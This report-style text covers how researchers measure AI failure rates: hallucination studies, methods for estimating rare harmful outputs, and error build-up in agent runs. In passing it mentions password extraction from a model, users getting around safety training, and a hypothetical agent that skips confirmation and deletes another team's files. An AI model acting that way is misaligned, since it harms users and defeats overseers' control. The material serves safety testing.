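AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard and gives the models no tools. In real work, many requests are easier, and a product may search the web or a database before answering. Studies of particular kinds of work give a better idea of what users encounter, although most of them also use inputs chosen for the study.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) compared recorded interviews with transcripts made in 2023 by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. About 1% of the transcripts of short audio segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence or false personal details.

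The word error rate, the usual benchmark for transcription, can easily hide invented text. If 1% of segments contain invented text half as long as their real speech, the word error rate rises by only half a percentage point. But if each segment independently has a 1% chance of containing invented text, a long interview with 100 segments has a 63% chance of containing at least one invention. Whisper's results from 2023 don't show how often current systems invent text.

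Legal research tools answer questions using a database of real cases, which should make hallucination less likely. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested leading products on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4 on its own hallucinated on 43%, so access to documents helped, but the tools still made far too many errors for lawyers to safely ignore.

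Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a rate of 17%, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about 21% of its complete answers were hallucinations (17 ÷ (17 + 65)). Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time, so over 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations. Some questions had false premises and others were meant to be difficult, so these percentages are not the rates for everyday legal research.

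A large 2025 study of AI answers about news shows how a broad definition can raise the rate. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union found that the assistants "misrepresented news content" in 45% of cases, in the words of the data site Voronoi. The 45% includes every answer with at least one significant problem, such as poor or missing sources. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers. The 20% is still an upper limit on hallucination in the narrow sense, because an outdated answer may have been true when its source was published.

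Williams and colleagues measured the lowest of these rates, 0.3%, in the only one of these studies to sample requests that people happened to send to a product. Their denominator includes every reply, even those with no facts to get wrong. A law firm can't assume its rate will be 0.3%, and a casual user shouldn't expect 33%.

AA-Omniscience can still help a company choose between models if the company knows how often its users ask questions that the model can't answer. Suppose 2% of requests are of this kind. A model that gives false answers to half of them would mislead users in 1% of all requests, and a model that does so for 4% of them would mislead users in 0.08%. These estimates assume that the model gives false answers as often to users as it does on the benchmark when it doesn't know the answer, and that it can't use a search engine. The company can check them by grading a random sample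 of real replies, which should cover replies that the product passes to another agent instead of a person.

### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court filings that cite cases invented by AI. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 instances in the United States, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one, the court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over filings that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

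The known total of cases has grown about eightfold, but as with other lists of incidents, we can't calculate a failure rate from it, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers prepared with AI or the citations in them. The failure rate implied by the 1,598 cases would be 1.6% if there were 100,000 such filings, but 0.016% if there were 10 million.

The tracker's count depends on people as well as models. An invented citation is recorded only if a lawyer uses AI, the model invents a case, the lawyer fails to check it, and a judge or opponent notices and puts it on record. Suppose that over a year the number of AI-assisted filings, the share that lawyers failed to check, and the chance that someone noticed an invention all doubled. The number of new entries would rise eightfold (2 × 2 × 2) with no change in how often the models invent citations.

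To turn the count into a rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings, look up every citation in a legal database, and record how many do not exist. This would catch invented citations that judges and opponents had missed. If 3,000 filings contained no invented citations, the rule of three would put the rate below one filing in 1,000. That rate would cover all filings, including those written without AI. To calculate a rate for AI-assisted filings, researchers would also need to know which lawyers had used AI. To calculate a rate for the models, they would need the drafts from before anyone checked them.

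## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A check of 3,000 court filings can show that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an invented citation, but AI developers also worry about much rarer failures. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million rollouts without a failure. Measuring a rate that low takes even more rollouts, because chance makes a count of *k* failures vary by about √*k*. A tester who wants a standard error of 20% needs to see about 25 failures, which takes about 25 million rollouts at a rate of one in a million. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which counts failures directly, can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

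Three kinds of method need far fewer rollouts. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from a source in which failures are more common, then corrects for the difference. *Splitting* breaks the path to a failure into stages that are each likely enough to observe. *Extrapolation* finds a trend in cases that testers can measure and extends it to cases they can't. Each method relies on an assumption, and if that assumption is false, the estimate can look precise and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

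### Low elicitation probabilities

The elicitation probability of a prompt (the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour) can be low without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around their safety training. They first generated one reply to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step, then randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each.

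| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would appear about equally safe in a test with one reply per request, although Llama can produce a harmful reply to nearly three times as many of the requests.

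A model graded the replies, so some of the flagged ones may be harmless. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, about 18% of requests would get at least one false flag in 10,000 replies each. That error rate could explain the whole figure for Olmo but not the 74% for Llama, unless the grader wrongly flags Llama's harmless replies much more often.

### Importance sampling

Call the model under test P and the substitute Q. Q might be a less safe version of the same model. The tester samples *n* replies from Q, grades them, and calculates:

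estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

The sum runs over the *n* replies. *I*(*x*) is 1 if reply *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise. *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the two models' probabilities of writing exactly that reply, and the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is the reply's *weight*.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in a million under P and 1 in 100 under Q. A batch of 1,000 replies from Q will contain about 10 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in a million.

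The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every failing reply that P can. Reply *x* appears in samples from Q with probability *Q*(*x*), so its average contribution is *Q*(*x*) × *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). *Q*(*x*) cancels, leaving *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*), and summing this over all replies gives the total probability of the failing replies under P.

A tester can apply the same arithmetic to the choice of prompts without knowing the model's probabilities. Suppose one request in 1,000 is about medicines, and the tester fills half of a 10,000-prompt test with such requests. Each medicine request then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 10 of them fail, they add 10 × 0.002/10,000 to the estimated failure rate, or 2 failures per million requests of all kinds.

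Angell and colleagues applied the formula to replies. They made Q by altering the model's internal activity, and blended it with the original model to keep the weights from varying too much. Estimates from 1,000 samples of Q mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples of P. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. In those tests, the reduction in samples was largest for the rarest behaviour.

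The comparison leaves out every request for which the direct count was zero, so it tests the method only on failures that happen about once in 10,000 replies or more often. The direct counts are also rough for the rarer failures. A count of 10 failures in 10,000 replies has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who wants an overall failure rate therefore needs estimates for many wordings.

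### Failures that the substitute rarely produces

A substitute can produce every kind of failure in principle and still give a wrong estimate almost every time. Suppose that P has two kinds of failure, A and B, and that Q produces A often but B almost never:

| | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |
| Failure B | 9 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 90 |

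The true failure rate is 10 in a million. A batch of 1,000 replies from Q will contain about 100 cases of A and, with 99.99% probability, none of B. The estimate will then be about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate. It will also look stable, because another batch would give nearly the same answer and the calculated standard error would be only about 10% of the estimate.

The formula is still correct on average. About one batch in 10,000 contains a case of B, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to 9%, or 9,000 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates, but a tester who runs one batch will almost certainly get an underestimate.

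Every failure in a typical batch here has the same weight, so testers won't see the uneven weights they often look for as a warning sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the weights in a sample can't show whether Q covers failures missing from the sample.

The problem also occurs in practice. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then estimated how often it still made particular security mistakes. For one mistake, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, at 1.3% of that rate, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the directly sampled rate. None of the failing programs from the direct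 sample had appeared among Q's failures. For another mistake, the estimate was 11 times too high, as happens when a failure like B does appear in the sample.

Good coverage is harder with long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its pieces of text. If P and Q differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 pieces, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000 (1.05^200).

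Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by training Q for the purpose. At each round, they adjust a copy of the model to make the failure more likely and penalise it for drifting too far from the original. This doesn't require any examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

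For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with the training of Q included. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. But the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could work out independently, such as whether certain words appear. A failure such as bad medical advice can take many more forms, so Q is more likely to miss some of them.

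### Splitting

A probability too small to measure directly can be the product of several that are easy to measure. Suppose an agent deletes another team's files only after four things go wrong: it runs out of disk space, finds the other team's folder, concludes that nobody needs it and skips the confirmation step. If each step has a 3% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the overall probability is 0.03^4, or about 8 in 10 million.

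A tester could run the agent 1,000 times, save the roughly 30 runs in which the disk fills up, and start 1,000 new runs from copies of those. About 30 of the new runs will reach the next stage, and repeating the process for each remaining stage brings the total to 4,000 partial runs. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 36% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 9.5 million full runs to match it. Copies of the same run aren't fully independent, so the actual reduction in runs would be smaller.

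Few failures have such clear stages, so the tester usually needs a *progress signal*, a measurement taken partway through a run that indicates how likely the run is to end in failure.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a form of splitting from physics to text. Their method works in this way:

1. The model starts a fixed number of replies, say 1,000, each with a weight of 1/1,000.
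2. At set points, the program pauses and sorts the unfinished replies into groups with similar progress signals.
3. It copies or discards replies until every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. The model continues every reply to the next pause.
5. When the replies are complete, the program adds up the weights of those that are failures.

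If 10 of the 1,000 replies look promising at the first pause, they have a total weight of 0.01. After the program copies them until there are 500, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 5 of the copies and none of the other replies end in failure, the estimate is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Because the original model writes all the text and each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program sorts the replies.

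A poor progress signal can still make any single estimate useless. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a tiny model continued a children's story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Direct sampling put the failure rate at 1.24 in 100,000. They ran each version of their method with 40 random seeds, using 14,336 samples per run. The best signal used the model's internal activity at first and the toxicity score later, which made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less than half as efficient as direct sampling.

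Even the best version's estimates had a spread between runs of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Their average was within about 4% of the reference rate, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reference rate is itself uncertain. It came from 1,048,576 direct samples that contained about 13 failures, a count compatible with any rate from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

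Splitting had a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changed after sampling. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the directly measured failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The version of splitting with the best signal in the first experiment gave 28.5. Importance sampling gave 12.1, because its substitute rarely produced the milder cases that now counted as failures. A company that expects to revise its safety rules could therefore reuse results from splitting more safely than results from importance sampling.

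A version of splitting can also search over prompts, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how often prompts lead to excessively long replies. The program keeps the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as long, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth in each of two rounds and a quarter of the final prompts produce replies that reach the target length, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.25%.

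Eshra and colleagues tested the method on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text. The failure rates can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

### Scoring the estimates

Researchers comparing these methods have to decide how bad each kind of error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that this choice can change which method looks best.

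Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because it depends almost entirely on the more common failures. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion failure has a negligible squared error, even though it implies the failure never happens. Squared error on a logarithmic scale gives the same proportional error the same penalty at any rate, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. The Itakura–Saito loss, another common measure, is also infinite for an estimate of zero. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates, with a loss of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

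When a method finds no failures, it often estimates their probability as zero. Earlier researchers dealt with these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on a small constant that the evaluator has to choose.

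One study compared several methods on language models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). Each method estimated how often random text would make a given word the model's top prediction, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The true values came from more than 4 billion samples. A new splitting method did best, or tied for best, when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A company might reasonably prefer the older method for deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough, but perhaps not for deciding which of many faults to investigate first.

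### Extrapolating to more prompts

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses near misses in a small test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. A prompt that produced only safe replies in the test still has an elicitation probability, and the highest of these probabilities rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. The forecast has six steps:

1. Draw a test set of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment.
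2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt, by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular bad reply.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/1,000 for the highest and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
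5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
6. For a deployment of *n* prompts, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10^−6 at a share of 1 in 100 and 10^−4 at a share of 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of prompts increases tenfold:

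| Number of prompts | Score | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The first two rows describe the test, and the other three are forecasts. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 replies would learn that a deployment of a million prompts will probably include a prompt that fails about once in 15 attempts.

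The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Anthropic assumed the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

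The same line can predict the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one reply. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the reply to prompt *i* is a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This can be high even if every *p*ᵢ is small. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

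Anthropic tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. For each of 19 substances, it used 100,000 model-written requests for dangerous information. It made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time. Most prompts are very unlikely to cause a failure, so a curve that fits the typical prompt can be badly wrong about the extreme ones.

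The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny because the researchers mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information.

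In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key word. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. This is better evidence for the method, but measuring the elicitation probabilities by sampling required at least a million replies.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts are more often too high than too low. It splits the forecast error into parts and shows that one part pushes the forecast upwards in nearly every realistic case. That part depends only on how many top scores the line uses and how much larger the deployment is. The bias is stronger than the 34% figure suggests, because even if the line gave exactly the right score for a share of 1/*n*, the worst of *n* prompts would exceed it 63% of the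 time.

Overprediction is usually the better error for a safety test, but forecasts can be too low when the test misses a rare and dangerous group of inputs. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps. The test set contained 0.15 of these layouts on average, so it had an 86% chance of containing none, while the deployment contained about three. A line fitted only to the safe layouts can't account for failures caused by the traps.

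In another example, the model had to keep a password secret. The line predicted that the worst prompt would extract it 35% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time. Real traffic could easily contain such groups, for instance if a few users share a new way of getting around a model's safety training. Anthropic's experiments didn't test this, because the test and deployment prompts came from the same source.

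As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its failures follow a straight line. Their first attempt often made failures more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk on a prompt. With that restriction, training reduced both the forecast error and the highest risk in their two small experiments. However, the method needs training examples from the dangerous group, and a developer may not know the group exists.

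### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

A developer can also estimate a safe model's failure rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a modified version that rarely refuses requests. They created a series of models between the two by mixing their scores for each next piece of text. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as the mixture approaches the safe model, as long as the rate is below about 50%.

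Suppose the failure rate is 10% when the safe model makes up 40% of the mixture, and 1% when it makes up 60%. The rate falls by a factor of ten for every 20 percentage points, so the line predicts 0.01% for the safe model alone. The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement were 2%, which could easily happen by chance with 100 rollouts, the prediction would be 0.08%, eight times as high.

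Pernice and Aranguri report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling to rank prompts by failure rate. They took prompts that had produced no failures in 100 rollouts and tested how well each method could identify those that would produce at least one failure in 100,000. A method could do this well even if all its estimates were ten times too high, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated rates.

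Reichherzer and colleagues checked their method, ALE, against direct counts of failures. ALE needs only one batch of about 1,000 graded rollouts from a less safe mixture. It uses the probabilities of the failing replies to calculate how quickly the failure rate is changing at that point, which gives the slope of the line. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

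The same batch can also provide an importance-sampling estimate. In the case where importance sampling was 77 times too low, extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the batch contained nearly all the forms of the failure, importance sampling was usually closer. A large disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning. Agreement is less reassuring, because both can be far too low. For one coding mistake, extrapolation was about 8 times too low and two versions of importance sampling were 18 and 24 times too low.

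### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Range tested | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Exact probabilities of replies under the model and a substitute | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful replies, 1 in a billion for simple text events | Much too low, with a narrow interval, when the substitute misses a kind of failure |
| Splitting | Ability to pause and copy unfinished replies, or to vary prompts | About 1 in 100,000 for whole replies, 1 in a billion for single words | Zero or widely scattered estimates when the progress signal is poor |
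| Extrapolation to more prompts | Elicitation probability of each test prompt | Deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test | Usually too high, but too low when the test misses a dangerous group |
| Extrapolation between versions | Next-word scores from two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 | Too high or too low when the trend bends |

Developers can use any of these methods on their own models. Outside testers usually can't access a model's internal activity or full probabilities, so they can only use splitting over prompts or extrapolate from repeated sampling.

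None of the methods can correct for a poor grader, and in importance sampling a single false positive can make the estimate far too high. A real failure in the first example had a weight of 1/10,000, but a harmless reply that both models write equally often has a weight of 1. If the grader wrongly flags one such reply in a batch of 1,000, the estimate rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

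Researchers have checked very little of this on leading models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still in its infancy. They estimated how often a children's story model with only 8 million parameters would produce text that is very hard to read, and they expect that applying such methods to industry models will take wide collaboration between specialists. Anthropic's forecasts covered a leading model of 2024, and Eshra and colleagues tested two newer ones for a single behaviour, using artificial prompts. None of these studies compared an estimate with the failure rate of a released product.

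None of the studies measured the failure rate of complete agent runs. Pernice and Aranguri expect their method to work for any test with a pass or fail result, including long conversations, and Angell and colleagues give a formula for several turns, but neither team tried it. An agent may write tens of thousands of words in one run, which makes importance weights vary extremely. Splitting requires a copy of every file and database at each pause. With Anthropic's method, 1,000 tasks with 100 rollouts each would take 100,000 hours if each rollout lasted an hour, or about four days with 1,000 agents working at once. A large developer could run that many, but 100 rollouts would usually include no failures for a task that fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

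## Measuring how errors build up over a long task

An agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, so even a tiny error rate per step can ruin most runs. The outcome depends just as much on whether one mistake makes others more likely and whether the agent can repair the damage.

### The independent-step model

In the simplest model, each step has the same probability *p* of being right, steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of *t* steps is then *p*^*t*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100), and one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%.

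Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*:

*t* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. A test of 1,000 single steps could easily miss the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%, even though it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

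### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and no planning to do, so it could fail only in carrying out the instructions.

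The main test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the independent-step model, a failure rate this high would require an accuracy below 95.5% (0.5^(1/15)) on each step.

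Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

The growing length of the conversation could have caused this. To find out, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the record, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record but got worse when it contained errors. This may be because language models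 learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which makes another mistake the most likely continuation after a series of them.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the share of wrong answers in the record, even when all of them were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. If the deletion explains the result, an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in its context may be less protected.

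Telling a model to recheck its earlier total worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the rechecking soon filled their context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but this would not suit a task where early details matter later.

With reasoning, models could also do far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If each addition had the same chance of error, these limits would mean about one error in 9,750 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude. A test of 1,000 single additions would probably show no errors from GPT-5 and at most one from Claude, so it would be unlikely to distinguish them.

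The evidence for self-conditioning in more realistic work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it, and nobody altered the records in these runs to test which explanation was right.

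### Errors that the agent repairs

The independent-step model is too pessimistic about agents that notice and undo their mistakes. Suppose that at every step a run is either on track or in error. A run on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at the next step, and a run in error has a 20% chance of getting back on track. In the long run, the number of runs going wrong must equal the number recovering. If *e* is the share in error:

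0.01 × (1 − *e*) = 0.20 × *e*

This gives *e* = 0.01/0.21, so about 5% of runs are in error at step 100. Without recovery, 63% would have failed by then. The agent still makes at least one mistake in 63% of its runs, but usually repairs it within a few steps.

A tester who records only the final result can't tell an agent that repairs its errors from one that seldom makes any:

| Agent | Chance of error per step | Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
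|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs its errors | 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Rarely errs, never recovers | 0.05% | 0% | 95% | 61% |

The two agents would get the same score on a 100-step test and very different scores on a longer one.

Real agents also make mistakes they can't undo. A booking agent can correct a wrong date until it pays for the ticket. If one in 20 of the first agent's mistakes were permanent, about 5% of its runs would contain a permanent mistake by step 100, and 38% by step 1,000. On very long tasks, the rate of permanent mistakes matters more than the rate of all mistakes.

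### Time horizons

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

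In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. The 27 hours are how long a person would take to do the work, and the agent may finish much sooner.

The figure doesn't apply to work that depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

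### From 50% success to 99%

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. Ord found that a constant *hazard rate* could explain METR's earlier results. The hazard rate here is the chance of failing during each minute of human work, for a run that has not yet failed. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

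0.5^(*t*/*H*)

The horizon, *H*, behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. As Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, an agent that has completed any part of a task without failing would still have a 50% chance of getting through another stretch of length *H*. The length of task it can complete with success rate *s* is *H* × log₂(1/*s*), so a 27-hour horizon would imply task lengths of about 8.7 hours at an 80% success rate and 23 minutes at 99%.

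METR's estimates of the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time are shorter than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) relays METR's estimates for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would give 44 minutes at 80%. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 14.5 hours for 50% and 63 minutes for 80% in February 2026. Ord's model would give 4.7 hours at 80%.

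Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the rate probably falls with length, so agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate suggests and better on tasks beyond the 50% horizon. The change followed a reanalysis by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

0.5^((*t*/*H*)^κ)

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is the same as Ord's original model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's values as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. These are the task lengths that each version would predict from a 27-hour horizon:

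| Success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The choice of curve hardly affects the estimated task length near 50% reliability, where most of the data are, but at 99% it changes the estimate by a factor of 17. To measure the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability, a tester has to run many short tasks and count the failures.

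A falling hazard rate can be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors become more likely as a run continues. They compared early and late turns of the same run, while METR's data come from different tasks. A mixture of tasks can produce a falling rate even if the rate for each task is constant. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per hour on half of all tasks and at 50% per hour on the rest. It completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks and 61.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour cuts the success rate by only 17%, compared with 25.5% for the first, because most of the remaining successes are on tasks with the 1% failure rate.

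### How exact the horizons are

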